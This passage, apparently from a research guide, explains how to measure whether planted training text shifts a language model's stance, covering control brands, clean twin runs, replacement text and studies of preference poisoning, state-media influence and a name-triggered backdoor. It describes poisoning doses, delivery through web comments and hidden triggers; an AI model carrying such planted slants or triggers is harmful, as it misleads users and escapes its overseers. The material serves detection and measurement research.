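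at every time *t* before the treatment, where *Y* is the measured outcome. Here the times would be checkpoints saved before the poison. With only one baseline score, the blend can match the number of mentions as well. Weights of 52% on Ostrel, 42% on Quenby and 6% on Bellgrove reproduce both Tarnwick's stance and, on the logarithmic scale, its mentions.

Suppose that after the update Tarnwick has risen by 9 points, Ostrel by 5, and Quenby and Bellgrove by 2 each. Subtracting Ostrel's rise leaves 4 points that might be due to the poison. Subtracting the blend's rise of 3.6 points leaves 5.4, and subtracting the plain average of the three controls leaves 6. All three choices are defensible, so the investigator has to fix the list and the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the answer they preferred.

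The nearest neighbour is easy to explain, but the estimate then includes everything peculiar to Ostrel. Even closely matched entities can react differently. In a poisoning experiment, Churina and colleagues found that effects varied between propositions even when the planted text followed the same training schedule. A blend averages out some of these peculiarities, so its estimates usually vary less. It may also fit the baseline better. In *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, a synthetic control followed earlier death rates more closely than matching did.

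However, a blend's score cannot fall outside the range of its candidates' scores. If Tarnwick scored higher than every candidate, no set of weights would match it. Even a close fit can be weak evidence, because three candidates are enough to match two numbers exactly, and the blend might still drift quite differently from the target.

### When matching on the baseline creates an effect

Every stance score contains some noise. Some candidates score the same as the target because the model really does hold that stance towards them, and others only because of noise. When the investigator measures again, the scores of the second group tend to move back towards their usual level. This is regression to the mean, and it can look like an effect of poisoning.

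Suppose a well-liked brand has a true stance of 60%, its possible controls average 50%, and half the variance among their scores is noise. The controls that score 60% before the update will have a true stance of about 55% on average. If the update changes nothing, the target will still score about 60% afterwards, but these matched controls will drop to about 55%. Subtracting the controls' change from the target's then produces a five-point gain that never happened. Without matching, the target and controls would have stayed at 60% and 50%, and the estimate would have been zero. For an unpopular target, the error is negative and resembles the effect of hostile poison.

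The size of this error depends on reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. With reliability *r* and no real change, the false effect is $(1-r)$ times the true gap between the target and the average candidate. If the noise is independent each time, averaging *k* baseline measurements raises the reliability to

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

In the example, a single measurement has a reliability of 0.5 and gives a false effect of five points. Averaging four measurements raises the reliability to 0.8 and cuts the false effect to two points, and averaging sixteen cuts it to about 0.6 points. The repeats should use new questions as well as new answers to the old ones. If several checkpoints from before the poison are available, scoring all of them also averages out the model's fluctuations during training.

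If the earlier model was saved, the investigator can still measure its past state, which researchers on hospitals or schools can seldom do. The investigator can therefore also choose controls with one set of baseline scores and calculate the change from a second, independent set. Candidates that scored high by luck in the first set have already fallen back in the second, so their fall no longer counts as a change. This removes the false effect of measurement noise, though the controls still differ from the target more than their first scores suggested.

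Illenberger and colleagues simulated how often matching produces false alarms. Each simulation had one treated unit, 40 controls, four measurements before the treatment and four after, and no treatment effect. Without matching, the test reported an effect about 5% of the time, as it should. Nearest-neighbour matching on the earlier outcomes raised this to between 9% and 29%, and synthetic control raised it to between 16% and 40%. Synthetic control did worse because its estimates had the same kind of bias but less variance, which made the wrong answer look more certain. Matching on the earlier trend caused almost no extra false alarms.

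In these simulations the treated unit's average lay between one and five standard deviations above that of the controls, and the error at first grew with the distance. The risk is much smaller for a target that is typical of its category. Regression to the mean can also hide a real effect. If hostile poison lowers a well-liked target's score while the matched controls fall back towards their usual level, both drop and the poison seems to have had little effect. Favourable poison would look stronger than it was. Illenberger and colleagues propose estimating this bias and subtracting it. The correction brought the false-alarm rate back to 5% when the noise followed a normal distribution, but the rate still reached up to 12% when extreme values were common.

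### Whether to match on stance at all

This does not mean that investigators should always avoid matching on baseline stance. Ham and Miratrix (2022), in *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, worked out when it does more good than harm. Their model has a hidden trait *θ*, which here could be a brand's reputation in the text that the model has read. The trait affects the score with strength $\beta_0$ before the treatment and $\beta_1$ after it. If the target and the average control differ by *δ* in this trait, the errors are

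$$\text{without matching: } (\beta_1-\beta_0)\,\delta \qquad\qquad \text{with matching: } \beta_1\,\delta\,(1-r)$$

The error without matching comes from drift that depends on reputation, and the error with matching comes from regression to the mean. Matching gives the smaller error, or at least no larger one, when

$$r \ge 1 - \left|1 - \frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}\right|$$

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second round of supervised fine-tuning erased the differences in starting point, so $\beta_1$ was close to zero. After training like that, matched controls give almost no error, while unmatched ones leave the whole difference in starting points as error. DPO preserved the differences, so $\beta_1$ was about equal to $\beta_0$, and when that happens unmatched controls are already fair and matching can only add error. For a training stage that strengthens existing leanings by 10%, matching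 helps only if the reliability is above about 0.91.

An investigator rarely knows these strengths but can estimate them roughly by checking whether high-scoring and low-scoring controls drifted differently. *Difference-in-differences and matching on outcomes* (2019) recommends reporting the estimates with and without matching. It also warns that checking whether the target and controls followed parallel paths beforehand is unreliable after matching, because matching itself can make them look alike.

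Stable traits are safer to match on. Ham and Miratrix found that matching on them generally reduces bias, except when two biases had happened to cancel. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) likewise finds that regression to the mean is a danger only for outcomes and traits that vary over time. Category and language do not change between measurements, and a count over the whole corpus has no sampling error. It is therefore sensible to match on these first and add baseline stance only after measuring it many times.

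### Real brands or invented ones

Some experiments avoid the search for similar brands by inventing them. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (Kriplani and Wang, 2026) does this in IBIBench, a benchmark on generative engine optimisation (GEO). GEO is the practice of shaping web content so that chatbots will mention a brand. IBIBench has 60 invented brands, five in each of 12 domains such as finance, travel and health. Each brand has a name, a short description and a function. The benchmark pairs 1,000 web articles with two brands each and adds a single mention of the brand to each article.

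Kriplani and Wang invented the brands to avoid manipulating the standing of real companies, and to keep existing popularity, reputation and prior exposure from affecting the results. The pairings were also settled before any mentions were inserted, so brands could not be picked for how easily they fitted. Control entities need to be chosen in advance for the same reason.

In IBIBench, a search system retrieves articles with inserted text, and a language model with unchanged weights writes an answer from them. The results therefore do not show how a stance changes when a model trains on planted text. The brands can still be used in a training experiment, where one of the five in a domain could be the target and the other four its controls. All five would start with equal exposure and have no news events.

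An invented name has to be new to the model. Chu and Hou searched the web for each candidate name and then asked language models whether they recognised it, which left 36 names. Du and colleagues discarded invented entities that appeared in the training data. Even a new name has associations, since it may sound expensive or resemble the name of a medicine. Researchers therefore still need to measure the model's baseline stance toward it.

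The drawback of invented brands is that models treat unfamiliar brands differently. Chu and Hou gave models ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. But when the choice was between one real and one invented brand, the invented brand won half the time with a customer rating only about 0.075 stars higher.

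Monaco and colleagues found a smaller gap with longer texts. They asked four models to rank five product pages, and changed only the names on one of them. That page's average rank was 3.21 with its real brand and product names and 3.65 with invented ones, where 1 is best. In this experiment at least, whether a brand existed mattered more than how popular it was. A less popular real brand ranked 0.19 places better than an invented one when both carried the same invented product name, but the page did not rank significantly higher under a popular real brand than under a less popular one.

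Both experiments put the product information in the prompt, so they measure how models treat unfamiliar names, not how training changes that treatment. They still give reason to doubt that an invented brand would drift like an established one. During an ordinary update, a model's stance on a real brand changes partly because the new data contain reviews, complaints and news about it, while an invented brand has no such coverage. As a control for HP, an invented brand would account for a general change in the model's tone or the judge's scoring, but not for the effect of new text about printer makers. If the target is real, most of its controls should be real too. A few invented names can still serve as a check, because if their scores move, text about them cannot be the reason.

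When the experimenter invents the target brand, the planted text both introduces the brand to the model and praises it. If the control brands are absent from the training data, the model's stance towards the target may become more favourable simply because training has made its name familiar. The experimenter can separate the effect of familiarity from that of praise by giving each control brand as many neutral mentions as the target has favourable ones.

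## A second training run without the poison

Control entities stand in for the target, whereas a clean twin, the same training run without the planted text, includes the target itself. Anything else that would have changed HP's score, such as ordinary reviews in the new data, changes it in both runs and cancels out. The estimate is one subtraction between two finished models,

$$\hat\tau = Y_T^{\text{poisoned}} - Y_T^{\text{clean}}$$

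and it needs no score from before the poison.

### What the twins have to share

The two runs should start from the same weights, preferably ones that have already had a lot of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied networks partway through training, altered one copy slightly, and trained both copies on identical data with all other randomness removed. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the two copies to different end states. This effect faded quickly as training went on, and pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although further pretraining made some language models less stable.

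If the poisoned and clean runs both start from random weights, the first poisoned passage slightly changes one of them, and the two may then diverge in ways unrelated to the passage's content. A shared seed does not prevent this. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model a second time with the same seed but on different hardware, and the copy behaved barely more like the original than a run with a different seed did. It is therefore better to start both runs from one checkpoint saved shortly before the first poisoned passage.

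The checkpoint has to include the optimizer state. The optimizer is the part of the training program that sets how far each weight moves, usually from running averages of recent corrections. If one run resumes with those averages and the other starts them from zero, the runs diverge before either trains on any poison.

Both twins also need the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and developers usually lower it towards zero at the end of training. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) built a modified copy of OLMo 2 1B. They used the public model's starting weights and its batches, but had enough compute for only 210 billion of its 4 trillion tokens. The public model's learning rate was still high at that point, so they followed its schedule for 90,000 updates and then lowered the rate to zero over 10,000 more. They then took the public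 model's checkpoint at update 90,000 and lowered its rate in the same way on unmodified data, so that both models in the comparison had finished training.

The order of the data matters because text that comes late in training tends to affect the final model more. Bordt and Pawelczyk marked some passages with a faint numerical pattern, and the later a passage came in training, the more easily they could detect its pattern afterwards. If favourable reviews of HP come near the end of one run and near the start of the other, the two runs' scores may differ even without poison.

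Planted text should replace other text, so that both runs train on the same number of tokens. If the experimenter adds it instead, the poisoned run gets extra training, and every later passage moves to a different batch and a different learning rate. The next section covers what the clean run should train on in place of the planted text.

Finally, both twins need the same post-training, with the same data, order and seeds. Post-training can change stances even without poison, so the comparison fails if only one twin goes through it. The order of the examples also matters here. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that it contributed about as much to the variation in scores as the random starting weights of the added final layer. Banaei and colleagues therefore post-trained both models themselves, although a finished version of the control model was already public.

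Twin models trained this carefully can perform very similarly overall. Bordt and Pawelczyk changed 1.8% of the training tokens, and their model answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for its twin.

### The first experiment on planted preferences

Zhang and colleagues introduced this kind of comparison for preferences planted in pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. In the poisoned versions of the training data, 0.1% of the text was planted. For their belief-manipulation test, the planted text covered 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with two opposite answers. Forty questions went into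 the training data with the answer the poisoner wanted, and ten were held back for testing.

The planted text was a set of conversations between a user and an assistant, written in the chat formats of five existing models. The researchers excluded the format they later used in post-training, because a real attacker would not know it. Post-training used clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation.

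The researchers scored both models with the swapped-name test and subtracted the unpoisoned model's result from the poisoned model's. For both products and facts, the poisoned models leaned consistently towards the planted side after post-training. The paper shows the increases only in bar charts without printed values, so their direction is clearer than their size.

The budget was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens. The planned release covers only seven poisoning settings for each model size, so the 100 pairs must have shared runs. If they split the budget equally, each pair had only about a million planted tokens, or 0.001% of the data.

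### Drawing the favoured side by lot

For the product pairs, Zhang and colleagues chose the favoured product at random. If they had always promoted the market leader, a clean model would probably have preferred most of the leaders already, and a high score for the poisoned model would have been little evidence of the poison's effect.

The draw removes this advantage on average. For pair *i*, let $b_i$ be the distance of the first product's score from 50% after clean training, so that the second product's score lies equally far on the other side. A fair coin sets $s_i$ to +1 if the first product is the favoured one and −1 if the second is. Without poison, the favoured products would average

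$$50\% + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i b_i$$

over *n* pairs. Each $s_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so the expected value of the sum is zero. This holds however the models came by their preferences, so it covers drift during training as well as preferences that were there at the start.

The cancellation is only approximate in any one experiment. If clean models typically lean 30 points one way or the other, the average will usually be off from 50% by about 4 points with 50 pairs ($30/\sqrt{50}$) and by about 17 points with three. A clean run measures this error, so the two precautions work best together.

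For the factual pairs, the researchers always planted the false answer instead of drawing one at random. A competent clean model should therefore prefer the planted answer in well under 50% of pairs, and in fewer still as it learns more. If a clean model preferred the false answer in 30% of pairs and a poisoned one in 45%, the poison would have had a 15-point effect, but the poisoned model would still usually prefer the truth, so researchers could detect the effect only by comparing it with the clean run.

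### Smaller doses, and what survives tuning

Graf and colleagues returned to the question in July 2026, using weaker doses of poison and a realistic way to deliver it, through comments on ordinary websites. They estimated that 3.4% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, had comments. When they inserted comments into copies of such pages, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of a modern training corpus. Together, these figures imply that about one page in 750 could carry a planted comment into the training data. A comment is a small part of its page, so the share of planted tokens would be lower than the share of pages, and the lower poison rates in their experiment are therefore the more realistic ones.

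Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned run promoted one entity over its rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The pairs and their favoured sides came from Zhang and colleagues' examples. After pretraining, Graf and colleagues fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety data, with supervision. The table shows the clean models' scores and how many points higher the poisoned models scored, averaged over the three pairs. The last column is the effect after fine-tuning divided by the effect before it.

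| Parameters | Clean score before tuning | Effect at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% poison | Clean score after tuning | Effect at the same three rates | Share surviving at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 3.0, 9.5, 18.6 | 56.5% | 1.8, 5.5, 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 4.7, 16.0, 20.1 | 55.1% | 3.1, 5.3, 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 6.5, 15.1, 19.6 | 54.8% | 4.2, 2.9, 4.9 | 25% |
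| 709 million | 52.1% | 11.1, 17.6, 20.7 | 53.5% | 1.5, 2.7, 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 11.2, 18.7, 19.0 | 51.3% | 2.3, 3.3, 2.6 | 14% |

Before tuning, the highest poisoning rate added about 19 to 21 points at every model size. The lowest rate added 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. Larger models may not be more susceptible to poisoning, because they were also trained on more text. A rate of 0.001% gave the smallest model about 26,000 planted tokens and the largest about 520,000.

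Tuning removed most of the effect. At 1.3 billion parameters and the highest rate, the poisoned model scored 71.5% before tuning and the clean one scored 52.5%. After tuning, they scored 54.0% and 51.3%. The effect fell from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6 (Graf and colleagues' figure, computed before rounding), so about 14% of it remained.

Someone without the clean run might measure from 50% instead. The effect would then seem to fall from 21.5 points to 4.0, with 19% of it surviving. The error is worse in the smallest model. At the highest rate, its tuned score was 63.9%, which is 13.9 points above 50% but only 7.4 above the clean model, so the surviving share would seem to be 58% instead of 40%. All ten clean scores were above 50%, so measuring from 50% exaggerates the poison's effect every time. If the favoured sides had been the less popular ones, it would have hidden some of the effect.

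The clean model also has to be at the same stage of training as the poisoned one. Tuning lowered the largest clean model's score by 1.2 points and raised the 150-million-parameter clean model's score by 1.9. Comparing the largest poisoned model after tuning with the largest clean model before tuning would have given an effect of 1.5 points.

Some of the apparent loss after tuning may come from a change in test format. Graf and colleagues tested each untuned model in the format of its own poison, but each tuned model in the standard chat format. A preference could remain in the weights and show less in a format unlike that of the planted text. Graf and colleagues also tried poison with "Q" and "A" labels and poison with no labels. Before tuning, both worked about as well as the conversation format. After tuning, the labelled poison still added 2.2 points in the largest model, while the model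 trained on unlabelled poison scored 0.3 points below the clean model.

The small effects after tuning are hard to tell from noise. Each average is based on 60 test questions, 20 for each pair, so a difference of 2.6 points amounts to fewer than two questions. The effects also don't always grow with the dose. In the two largest models, the middle poisoning rate left a larger effect than the highest rate. The paper reports no confidence intervals or repeated seeds for these scores, and it does not state whether the clean and poisoned runs shared a seed and data order. The effects of around 20 points before tuning are much less likely to be noise.

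Zhang and colleagues did find an effect after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using a smaller dose per pair. The two experiments used different tuning data and conversation formats, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

### The pairs each run left alone

Each poisoned run in Graf and colleagues' experiment concerned only one of the three pairs, so the other two could have served as control entities. For example, a model trained on praise for Citroen could also have answered the questions about Boeing and Pfizer. They report no scores for these control questions.

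Those scores would have shown whether the untouched pairs also changed, which would point to either run noise or an effect of the poison beyond its target. If the poison affects only its target, the runs poisoned with praise for Boeing or Pfizer also serve as clean runs for Citroen. The published results cover 15 poisoned runs for each model size, five for each of three pairs (three rates in the conversation format and two other formats at the highest rate). Ten of those would have been clean for any given pair. Citroen would then have had eleven clean runs at 1.3 billion parameters instead of one, and their spread would have indicated whether 2.6 points is unusual. The models already exist, so this would take only more scoring.

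Cars, aircraft and vaccines are poor matches for one another by the previous section's standards. That matters less here, because comparison with the model trained without the poison already accounts for drift specific to cars.

### What a twin costs

A twin takes as much computing as the part of training it repeats. Graf and colleagues' largest run took about nine hours on four servers of H100 processors. Bordt and Pawelczyk's took 15 days on a single server with eight H100s, and they estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model, with training scaled up in proportion, would need several weeks on 16 such servers. In practice, only the developer could afford to repeat the pretraining of a large commercial model.

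Researchers can save compute by using a public run as the clean version, as Bordt and Pawelczyk did, and training only the poisoned one. Branching from a late checkpoint saves more. OLMo 2 1B's mid-training stage uses 50 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining, so repeating that stage takes about an eightieth of the compute that pretraining does. One clean run can also serve as the baseline for many poisoned ones.

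Running several experiments in a single model also reduces the compute needed. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten in theirs, though none measured stance. This works only if the experiments do not affect one another. To test this, they briefly continued training from a checkpoint on the data of one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all of them. Their ten experiments passed, but benchmarks failed because training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a harder version of it by 6.2 points. They advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour, as planted praise for a printer brand and for its competitor would.

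Smaller models also take less compute to train, but they are poor substitutes for larger ones. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, 40% of the effect remained after tuning in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

In a real case, the developer already has the poisoned run and must train the clean one. To do so, they have to find and remove the planted text, and any they miss goes into the "clean" twin. Graf and colleagues' largest untuned model leaned almost as far at a poison rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%. If an investigator removed nine tenths of the poison from the higher dose, the "clean" twin would still score 71.2%, and the measured difference between the twins would be 0.3 points instead of 19. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that the poison didn't cause the change, unless the search for planted text was thorough.

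### When the twin has another seed

Sometimes an exact twin is impossible. The developer may not have kept the optimizer state or a record of the data order, or the only clean run may be a public one with a different seed. A twin with another seed still accounts for drift, but the two runs' random differences no longer cancel. If *s* is the poisoned run's seed and *s′* the clean one's,

$$\hat\tau = \tau + \left[Y_T(0,s) - Y_T(0,s')\right]$$

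The bracket averages zero over many pairs of seeds, so the estimate is noisier without being biased. If stance varies between clean runs with standard deviation *σ*, comparing one poisoned run with the average of *m* clean ones gives the noise a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}}$$

If *σ* is 2 points, the noise is 2.8 points with one clean run and 2.2 with five. Adding clean runs cannot bring the noise below 2 points, because the result of the single poisoned run also varies by chance. Reducing it further requires more poisoned runs.

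Averaging scores across many tasks hides much of the variation between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary runs of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by only 0.5 points in average benchmark score, and the estimated benefit of an extra training stage was between 1.7 and 1.9 points for every seed. But on a single test of grammar, the ordinary runs differed by 1.6 points and the estimated effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A stance towards one brand is more like the single test than the average. In *PolyPythias*, models that differed only in seed had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of its ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers whose training error had spiked. Using such a run as the only clean twin would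 make the comparison useless, so the training curves are worth checking first.

When a second run can match only the starting weights or the data order, it is less clear which to match. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) suggests that data order may add somewhat more variation than the starting weights, whereas *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that the weights add slightly more. Sharing a checkpoint helps more than matching either one. When Banaei and colleagues tried to detect inserted documents, a reference run that shared their model's checkpoint but not its data order kept 92% of the exact twin's advantage over guessing.

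## What the comparison run reads in place of the poison

The comparison run needs other text in place of the poison, and the choice of that text determines what the difference between the two runs measures. Suppose someone has planted 2,000 web pages that discuss vacuum cleaners and praise Tarnwick, the invented brand. If the replacement text still discusses vacuum cleaners and names Tarnwick, the difference measures the effect of the praise alone. If it leaves those out too, the estimated effect of the poison also includes the effect of mentioning the topic and the brand.

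The scores below are invented. Each row is a run that is identical to the others except for those 2,000 pages.

| What the run reads | Tarnwick's score | Poisoned run minus this run |
|---|---|---|
| Praise of Tarnwick (the poison) | 66% | – |
| Neutral pages about Tarnwick | 61% | 5 points |
| Pages about vacuum cleaners that never name Tarnwick | 57% | 9 points |
| Unrelated web pages | 56% | 10 points |

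Write $Y(P)$, $Y(N)$, $Y(M)$ and $Y(U)$ for the four scores, from top to bottom. The largest difference is then the sum of three smaller ones:

$$Y(P)-Y(U) = \underbrace{Y(P)-Y(N)}_{\text{slant}} + \underbrace{Y(N)-Y(M)}_{\text{mention}} + \underbrace{Y(M)-Y(U)}_{\text{subject matter}}$$

Here the slant contributes 5 points, the mere mention of Tarnwick contributes 4, and the subject matter contributes 1. Two investigators could therefore report effects of 10 points and 5 points, and both be correct.

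### Choosing the replacement

Replacing the poison with **unrelated text** measures the effect of everything in the poison. This is a suitable way to find out what the poisoner's campaign changed, because other pages would have filled the same space without the campaign. A random sample from the rest of the training corpus is a reasonable substitute for those pages.

Replacing the poison with **neutral text about the same entity** isolates the effect of the slant. A company might admit to flooding the web but claim that ordinary product information would have had the same effect, and this comparison tests that claim. Separating slant from mere mention matters most for little-known brands, since Chu and Hou found that models strongly favour familiar names. If nearly all of Tarnwick's gain came from being mentioned, dull catalogue entries would have helped the poisoner almost as much as praise.

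**Text matched on topic, date and length** removes the effect of subject matter. News from the same month covers the same events, so matching on date keeps the events the same in both runs. Matching on length keeps the number of documents and tokens the same. The format should also match, because if the poison consists of questions and answers and the replacement is plain prose, only the poisoned run gets extra practice in the format that the test uses.

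A replacement page can also match the poison too closely. If it copies half its sentences from Tarnwick's press release, it contains some of the poison, and the difference between the runs will be too small. This is easy to do by accident with real corpora. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared Chinese state-coordinated media with CulturaX, a public training corpus drawn from the web. More than 3.1 million of the corpus's Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared substantial wording with the state material. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share rose as high as 24%. Only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, so removing official websites would have left most of them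 in. An experimenter who draws replacement text from such a corpus therefore has to compare its wording with the poison's as well as check its source.

Text that leaves a model's stance unchanged is hard to find, because even-handed pages may raise the stance of a model that starts out hostile to Tarnwick and lower that of one that starts out enthusiastic. The experimenter can at least have a fixed rater score the candidate pages before training and discard those that lean either way.

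When the poison compares two brands, the second run can train on the same pages with the names exchanged, rather than on neutral text. "Tarnwick outlasts Pendrake" then becomes "Pendrake outlasts Tarnwick", and the subject, format and number of mentions stay the same. If praise and criticism shift the score equally, half the difference between the runs is the effect of the slant, but these two runs alone cannot show whether they do. Suppose the run with exchanged names scores 52%. Half the difference from the poisoned run's 66% is 7 points, but compared with the neutral run's 61%, praise added 5 points and criticism took away 9.

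### Why not simply delete the planted text

Deleting the poison from the comparison run gives the two runs different amounts of training, so they reach the same later passages at different training steps. Adding the poison on top of the other data has the same effect. The difference in length is usually tiny in pretraining but can be large in fine-tuning. If a fifth of the fine-tuning examples are poisoned, deleting them removes a fifth of the training, and the comparison run may show less general drift just because it is shorter.

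The experimenter can preserve the data order by leaving each planted passage in its batch and excluding it from the loss. This keeps the batches aligned and the number of updates the same. But the model learns from fewer tokens, so this method suits low poison rates better than high ones.

### Three Chinese corpora in place of one another

Waight and colleagues' article includes a training experiment that shows how much the comparison text matters. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining separately on each of three Chinese-language corpora:

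- news articles that the Chinese state had scripted
- articles from state-controlled media that the state had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones
- general web text from CulturaX

They saved a checkpoint every 100 updates, up to 1,000 updates, or about 64,000 documents. They then applied the same fine-tuning on English instructions to every checkpoint and to the base model, a copy of the original model not trained on any of the three corpora.

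The test consisted of 144 prompts about China's leaders, institutions and politics. For each prompt, GPT-4o compared a further-trained model's answer with the base model's and picked the one more favourable to China. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the further-trained model's answer, and 50% again means no change.

The project page *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that, with Chinese prompts, the model trained on scripted news reached a win rate of roughly 80% after only 6,400 documents. But all three corpora made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by the other state media and then general web text.

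The 80% is a before-and-after result, so it includes whatever drift any Chinese text would have caused. The run on general web text shows that this drift occurred, in the same direction as the suspected effect.

Using the web-text run as the baseline removes the drift that comes from further training on Chinese text in general. The remaining change reflects everything that distinguishes scripted news from ordinary Chinese web pages, including its heavy coverage of politics. Using the other state media as the baseline also removes much of the effect of that subject matter, leaving something close to the effect of the scripting.

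The last comparison, with the matched unscripted articles, is the strictest and the better test of whether the scripts add anything. The web text is a better baseline for measuring the effect of state media as a whole, because the unscripted articles also came from state-controlled media and any slant they share with the scripted ones cancels out. Since all three corpora were Chinese, neither comparison shows how much of the common rise came from the Chinese language and how much from further training of any kind. A fourth run on English text would have helped separate the two.

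### How much of the shift remains

It is tempting to express such a result as the share of the shift that survives a stricter baseline. If $w_P$ is the win rate of the poisoned run against the base model and $w_R$ that of the run with replacement text, the obvious formula is

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{w_P - w_R}{w_P - 50\%}$$

With 80% for the scripted news and a hypothetical 70% for a replacement run, 10 of the 30 points would remain, or a third.

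A win rate records how often one answer beats another, though, not by how much. A model that became very slightly warmer on every question could win 100% of the time. The scale also compresses near its top, where a further gain in favourability produces few extra wins. One common correction converts each win rate to odds and takes the logarithm:

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{\ln\frac{w_P}{1-w_P} - \ln\frac{w_R}{1-w_R}}{\ln\frac{w_P}{1-w_P}}$$

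With the same two win rates, this gives 39% instead of 33%. It also predicts that the poisoned model would beat the replacement model in about 63% of direct comparisons. It is better to run those comparisons, giving the judge one answer from each model and leaving out the base model. This requires no more training and measures the difference between the two models without assuming anything about the scale.

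### Recency and LoRA

The experiment provides limited evidence about commercial models, partly because the Chinese documents came at the very end of pretraining, which probably strengthened their effect. In a commercial model's pretraining, state media would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. The documents came last in all three runs, so their timing does not explain why scripted news ranked first, though it may well have enlarged the gaps between the runs.

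The other is LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It takes far less memory than ordinary training but is more restricted in the changes it can make, and a stance learned this way may be stronger or weaker than one learned through full pretraining. Because the three runs again share the same method, the order of their win rates is better evidence than the size of any one.

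### Control questions where no second run exists

Outsiders cannot retrain commercial models, so Waight and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators judged which answer was more favourable without knowing which prompt each answer came from. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time.

That figure alone could mean that the model is more polite in Chinese. The researchers therefore included questions on other subjects, which serve the same purpose as control entities. On these questions, the annotators chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 52.8% of the time, which is no different from chance.

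But an average near 50% can hide differences that cancel out. Using a language model as judge, Waight and colleagues also found more favourable answers in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, so some "other subjects" are better controls than others. A later section covers this spillover.

The control questions also do not establish the cause of the China result. Ordinary Chinese writers may describe China more warmly than ordinary English writers do, even without state influence. The training experiment supports this possibility, because general Chinese web text also raised favourability. The audit of GPT-3.5 has no equivalent of the matched articles, so it cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the state's influence on what people write in it.

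### When clean text makes the poison work

The replacement text sets the baseline, and the text surrounding the poison can also change what the poison does. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported poisoned examples that had no visible effect until the experimenters added clean ones.

In their main experiment, they told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists and asked it everyday questions, some with the name Michael and others with a different name or none.

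The model never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. When trained on those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and prompts with other names or no name in German 0% of the time.

Adding clean lists also adds training, so the researchers checked whether the extra training was the cause. They trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many updates as they had used for the large mixture, and the rate remained 0%. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and still no clean ones, the rate was at most 4.0%. The content of the clean data also mattered. In a smaller mixture of 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean lists, the rate was 33.6%, but it fell to 0% when general instructions from the Alpaca dataset replaced all the clean lists.

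In Clarke and colleagues' explanation, every poisoned example contains both a task (continuing a list) and a trigger (Michael), so the model could link the German teacher to either. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, which they assume is to link the trait to the task, because the task is much more prominent than the trigger. Ordinary questions do not involve that task, so the trait never shows. Clean lists contain the task without the trait, so only the name can account for the trait.

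They put this into a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the original model's resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives *L* = 0.03 with the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. The formula cannot explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

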